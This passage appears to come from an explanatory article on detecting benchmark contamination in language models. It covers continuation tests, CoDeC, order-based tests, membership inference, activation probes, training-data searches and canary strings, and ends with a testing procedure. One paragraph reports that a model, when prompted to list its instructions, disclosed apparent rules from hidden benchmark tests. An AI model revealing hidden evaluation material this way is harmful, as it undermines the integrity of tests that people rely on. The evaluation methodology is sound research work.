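Uncertainty about the miss rate matters much less when asking whether exposure inflated the base model's score. In the table of possible exposures, the near-chance score barely changed the probability of a light leak, but such a leak would have added little to the score. The probability of a heavy leak, which would have added much more, fell almost to zero. And if an unexposed model would have done at least as well as a guesser, exposure can have added no more than the difference between the observed score and chance, whatever the prior probability of exposure.

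This reassurance covers only the score the team measured. The low zero-shot scores that Wen and colleagues cite do not limit how much contamination could have contributed to the models' much higher scores after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can make stored answers usable, as Magar and Schwartz found when models saw the test items early in pretraining.

A better prompt can have the same effect. Llama's score on GSM8K rose when Shrivastava and colleagues added examples, which shows that the original prompt failed to elicit much of the model's ability. It could have failed to elicit memorised answers too, so its miss rate was probably high. If 90% of datasets in the training data would score near chance with that prompt, compared with 95% of absent datasets, a near-chance score would lower an 80% prior that the dataset was present only to 79%.

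A team that plans to fine-tune should therefore calibrate the whole procedure, including the fine-tuning. It could fine-tune a contaminated Hubble model and its clean counterpart on the same examples, then compare their accuracy on items that were only in the contaminated model's pretraining data. A gap that appeared only after fine-tuning would measure the inflation that was not visible in the base model's score.

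## Tests that look for exposure more directly

The accuracy check measures how well a model answers a dataset's questions. Other tests examine whether the model can reproduce the dataset's text, how much probability it assigns to that text, or whether the text was available to train on. Some of them can detect exposure that leaves accuracy at chance.

### Letting the model write on

The simplest of these tests can reuse the few-shot prompt from the accuracy check. If the base model has memorised the test set, any further questions it writes after its answer may be real test questions. Researchers only need to be able to prompt the model and switch off the settings that end its output.

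*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) gave each model three to eight solved examples and a test question, then let it write until it reached a limit of 256 to 4,096 tokens. A program checked the output for other items from the test set, excluding the current question and the examples in the prompt. An item counted as leaked only if its question, any options or accompanying text, and its correct answer all appeared together. The program ignored capitalization and spacing but did not accept paraphrases. The table gives the share of items that each base model reproduced on six of the 20 benchmarks.

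| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| WinoGrande (commonsense) | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

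A complete match between a model's output and a dataset's text is usually very strong evidence that the text was in the training data, because the model is very unlikely to have produced it by chance. ERNIE wrote out HumanEval problems in the order of the test set and reproduced a misspelling, "examble". WinoGrande is an exception, because a model that sees one sentence of a pair in the prompt can write the other without having seen it in training.

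A match doesn't show that exposure raised the score. ERNIE scored 98.6% on OpenBookQA, but DeepSeek scored 95.8% without reproducing a single item.

Finding no matches is much weaker evidence, and the paper warns that it does not show that the training data were clean. A model usually has to see an item far more often in training to recite it in full than to choose the right option, so a few exposures might raise the score without producing any matches. The test also relies on the model continuing from one item to the next, which is likely if it was trained on a file of the whole test set but not if the items were on separate web pages.

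The results also depend on what counts as a match. HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's questions but can have different reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% together with the reference solution. Researchers should therefore report matches for questions alone as well as for questions with answers.

Researchers who have changed a dataset's format should also run this test on the original. In the Llama case, they should test the published TruthfulQA and GSM8K questions as well as the true-or-false versions that Wen and colleagues made from them.

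A continuation test could reveal a leak that the accuracy check missed because of a poor prompt or faulty scoring. How often this would happen is unknown, because none of the four models scored near chance on any of the 20 benchmarks.

### When examples make the text less probable

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) describes Contamination Detection via Context (CoDeC), which also puts examples from the dataset in the prompt but does not measure whether the model answers correctly. The method is based on the idea that examples from an unfamiliar dataset help a model predict the next item, because they show the dataset's style, vocabulary and structure. A model trained on the dataset has already learned these things, and the extra text may disrupt its recall of the item.

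The test needs the probability of each token, which open weights provide. For each item *x*, researchers calculate the average log-probability of its tokens, first with no other text and then with another randomly chosen item *e* in front of it. The difference is

Δ(*x*) = mean log *P*(*x* | *e*) − mean log *P*(*x*).

The CoDeC score is the percentage of items for which Δ is negative, so the added item made the text less probable. Zawalski and colleagues skip the first ten tokens of *x*, where the change of text has the most effect, and average Δ over five random choices of *e*. About 100 items are enough for a stable score.

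They treat scores above 80% as a warning sign, scores from 60% to 80% as ambiguous, and scores below 60% as no evidence of contamination.

If examples don't help and accuracy stays near chance, the accuracy check suggests that the dataset was absent, but under CoDeC the lack of benefit is a sign of exposure. Both results can be correct, because the accuracy check concerns the answers and CoDeC concerns the text. Suppose the model in the made-up case had read all 3,000 questions without their answers. It would still score about 50%, but adding one question might make the others less probable and so produce a high CoDeC score. CoDeC can therefore detect this kind of leak, which accuracy almost always misses. Zawalski and colleagues advise testing only text that would have appeared in training, such as the question itself, because added labels like "Question:" lower the score even for training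 data.

In tests on 13 models with known training data, CoDeC reached an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 89.6% for the best of three older methods. The AUC here is the probability that a randomly chosen training dataset scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing gives 50%.

That figure probably overstates how well CoDeC would detect a leaked benchmark. The training datasets were mostly large sources such as Wikipedia and GitHub, while the unseen ones included newer benchmarks, recently added books and news, so the two groups differed in more than exposure. A second experiment avoided this problem by comparing scores before and after fine-tuning models on a dataset. The scores rose above 90% every time. But fine-tuning is recent, concentrated exposure, and a few copies of a small benchmark early in pretraining might have much less effect.

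A high CoDeC score may also come from training on related data. After fine-tuning on MMLU questions, Pythia had a high score even on MMLU questions it had not been trained on, so CoDeC can't distinguish a leaked test set from a leaked training set of the same benchmark. Unseen datasets with very varied items can score up to 60%, because a random example does little to help the model predict the next item.

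Low scores are hard to interpret for very large models. Llama-Nemotron-Ultra, with 253 billion parameters, scored below 20% on every benchmark, while a related model with 4 billion parameters scored high on several. Zawalski and colleagues suggest that larger models rely less on memorisation. If so, a large model could score low even on a dataset it was trained on. They recommend comparing the model with others on the same dataset, including at least one that cannot have seen it and preferably one of similar size.

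### Testing the order of the items

Datasets usually circulate as files with the items in a fixed order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should assign it no higher probability than any other order. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) bases a statistical test on this, which needs only the model's log-probabilities for passages of text.

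The researchers divide the file into groups of neighbouring items, for example 1,000 items into 50 groups of 20. For each group *i*, they compare the published order with the average of about 50 random orders:

*s*ᵢ = log *P*(published order) − mean log *P*(shuffled orders).

They then test whether the average of *s*ᵢ across the groups is greater than zero. Unlike the thresholds for CoDeC, this test has a known false alarm rate. At the 5% significance level, it should flag about 5% of unseen datasets.

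Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on text that included ten test sets, to see how many copies of a set the test needed to detect it. The test missed all three sets that appeared once and easily detected all seven that appeared at least ten times, including TruthfulQA. In a further experiment, it became reliable at about four copies. Most current models train on far more text per parameter than the first model's roughly 14 tokens, which may dilute the copies and raise that threshold.

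The test can detect a leaked file even if the model can't answer any of the questions, and in principle even if the file contained no answers, so it is useful alongside a low score. But it detects only copies that preserve the published order, and will miss paraphrases, reshuffled copies and items scattered across web pages. A non-significant result therefore doesn't show that the dataset was absent.

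The test can give false alarms when the order of the items isn't arbitrary, for example when they are numbered or similar items are grouped together. Oren and colleagues suspected this problem in at least 14 of MMLU's subject files and checked for it by running the test on models that could not have seen the data. Dataset creators can prevent the problem by shuffling the items before publication and stating that they did so.

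### Likelihood tests and activation probes

Membership inference tries to determine whether a model was trained on a particular text. The simplest version treats an unusually low average loss per token as a sign that it was. A variant called Min-K% averages the loss over only the least probable tokens, on the theory that unseen text contains more tokens to which the model assigns very low probability. Other variants compare the loss with another model's loss on the same text, or with how well a standard program compresses the text.

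These tests need token probabilities but no correct answers, and the loss can reveal a leak that accuracy misses. But a low loss may also mean that the text is simple, common or similar to other training text. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* took seen and unseen texts from the training and test splits of the same sources to remove such differences. Averaged over 12 versions of the tests, the AUC for individual texts was close to guessing, ranging across sources from 49.0% to 51.8% for Pythia-6.9B and from 49.0% to 53.3% for OLMo-2-7B. When the seen and unseen texts came from different sources, the AUC depended mainly on which source was easier to predict.

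The tests did better on some fine-tuning data, with an AUC of up to 99.4% on one medical dataset. But they can still fail after fine-tuning. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* found that most detectors performed close to chance when advanced reasoning models had a final round of training on benchmark solutions.

A signal too weak to classify one text may still be detectable across a whole dataset. Suppose a test has an AUC of 52%. With 1,000 suspect items and 1,000 unseen ones, this is about 1.5 standard errors above guessing, which could easily be luck. With 5,000 of each, it is about 3.5. The comparison works only if the two sets differ in nothing but exposure. If the unseen items are slightly harder to predict, a larger sample will make that difference look like contamination.

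Activation probes look for signs of exposure in a model's activations, the numbers it calculates at each layer as it processes text. Researchers record activations for suspect items and for reference items that the model has not seen, then train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. This requires access to the model's weights. Braun (2026) explains in *Excess Separability* that high classifier accuracy can be misleading, because if the reference items are newer than the suspect ones, the classifier can separate them by topic or style. Braun cites research in which classifiers that never used the language model did well on several popular membership inference tests for this reason.

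Braun's method, published in August 2026, requires reference items that a reader could not tell apart from the suspect ones. It records activations before the answer appears, because otherwise a classifier might detect whether the model can answer the question. It also compares the classifier's performance at different layers with a baseline meant to account for differences in the text itself.

The method worked in simulations. On real models it found no contamination, even in models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. One result looked significant, with a *p*-value of 0.0075, but the *p*-value rose to 0.0745 when Braun included the uncertainty in the baseline. It is still unknown whether language models have a detectable internal signal of familiarity. For now, when a probe finds nothing, it adds almost no support to the conclusion that a low score means the dataset was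 absent from training.

### Searching training data

If a model's training data is public, researchers can search it for the dataset's items. For other models, they can search public corpora to find out whether the items were on the web for a developer to collect. Neither search requires access to the model.

In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search engine that anyone can use through a web page. It covers 46 terabytes of text, including two public training corpora, the Pile and DCLM-baseline, and three web crawls from early 2025. To check whether a corpus contained a question, they took 50-character strings from the question, one starting at each word, and counted it as "dirty" if at least 80% of the strings appeared in the corpus.

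In DCLM-baseline, 27.7% of the sampled MMLU questions were dirty. Of all dirty items in that corpus, 82.6% appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, and 10.9% appeared without an answer. In the January 2025 crawl, 30.2% of dirty items appeared without an answer, which is the kind of leak a low score is least able to rule out.

Finding the text in a model's own corpus shows that the model was trained on it, unless the developer filtered it out first. Finding it in a public corpus makes this more likely. Finding no match is weaker evidence, because the search looks only for exact matches and the developer may have used other sources. Xu and colleagues found no contaminated HumanEval problems in the Pile, DCLM-baseline or the January 2025 crawl, yet ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval. They found only 0.2% of GSM8K in DCLM-baseline and 5.5% in the January crawl, while ERNIE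 reproduced 80.1%.

Exact searches also miss items with different wording but the same content. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* describes a search for these semantic duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3, an open-data model. A training item counts as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. For example, one problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the search found a different program that does the same thing.

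The researchers searched a random 1% of the pretraining data and all the data from later training stages. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and selected the training items closest to each test problem. They then used a language model to check whether each pair matched. The search found at least one semantic duplicate for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site, and for every problem in MBPP. Standard methods for removing test data would each have caught at most 6.5% of these pairs.

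The paper calls these figures lower bounds because the judge missed some real duplicates and most of the pretraining data was not searched. But the judge also wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of unrelated pairs in a hand-checked sample. With 100 candidates per problem from each training dataset, even a much lower error rate would give many problems a false match. The totals therefore depend on a second, stronger model that rechecked the accepted pairs.

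The figures cover all stages of training, so they don't describe the base model alone, but the search also found duplicates for both benchmarks in the pretraining data. Many MBPP tasks are ordinary programming exercises that people would write about even if the benchmark didn't exist. The training data could therefore contain equivalent problems without containing MBPP's exact text, so a definition of "absent" has to specify whether equivalent problems count.

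### Dates, private datasets and marker strings

A release date after the training cutoff is often stronger evidence of absence than any test of the model. But the relevant date is when the items first existed, which may be long before the dataset's release. Xu and colleagues found that some benchmarks take their items from existing web pages. Developers may also state the cutoff only roughly or add newer data later.

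Evidence from dates applies to one model at a time. Xu and colleagues found no dirty GPQA questions in the Pile or DCLM-baseline, but 0.9% of the questions were dirty in the January 2025 crawl and 2.0% in the next one.

Keeping a dataset private keeps it out of web crawls, but testing a model through its developer's service can still leak the questions. This may have happened with the Federal Reserve dataset FOMC. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* notes that OpenAI trains on conversations with users, and that these could include versions of benchmark items. Tests that the model can't see during an evaluation can also be public. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, when prompted to list its instructions, included apparent rules from hidden tests on 34 of 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that is available online.

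A compromise is to publish a random part of a dataset and keep the rest private. If the made-up team published 1,500 of its 3,000 questions, the private 1,500 would be an ideal comparison set for later models, because the two halves would differ only by chance. A clear difference in accuracy or loss between them would be good evidence of exposure. The private half would also give likelihood tests and activation probes the matched reference items they usually lack.

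Dataset creators can also put a canary, a long random string that appears nowhere else, in every file. Developers can use it to find and remove the files. If they don't, outsiders can check whether a model reproduces the canary or assigns it an unusually high probability. Because the canary is random, they can compare its probability with those of other strings generated in the same way. A model that had not been exposed to the canary would have a one in 1,000 chance of ranking it above 999 such strings.

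Such a result shows that the model trained on the marker, but not necessarily on the items, since people may quote the marker when discussing the dataset. A negative result is weak evidence that the items were absent, because copies of them often circulate without the marker. Creators also have to add the marker before publication, so it can't help with datasets already online without one.

### A procedure for models with open weights

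A researcher who can download a base model but can't inspect its training data could proceed as follows.

1. Decide what "absent" means for the study, and fix the thresholds for all tests in advance. Five independent tests with a 5% false-alarm rate each would give at least one false alarm 23% of the time.
2. Establish when the items, and any sources they came from, first appeared. Compare those dates with the model's training cutoff.
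3. Search public corpora and code repositories for the original questions. Record whether the answers appear with them.
4. Run the few-shot prompt with stopping switched off, then repeat this with the dataset's original format. If the model writes out complete test items that it could not have derived from the prompt, conclude that it trained on at least part of the dataset.
5. If the published order is arbitrary, run the order test on the original file. Run it on a model that cannot have seen the file as well.
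6. Calculate CoDeC scores from the question text alone, for the model under test and for clean models of similar size. Treat a high score as a sign of exposure to this dataset or closely related data.
7. If there are matched items that the model cannot have seen, compare its loss and accuracy on the two sets. Without such items, leave out likelihood tests and activation probes.
8. Interpret the near-chance score last, using a miss rate estimated on datasets that similar models are known to have trained on. Report every test, including those that found nothing, with the smallest leak that each could have detected.
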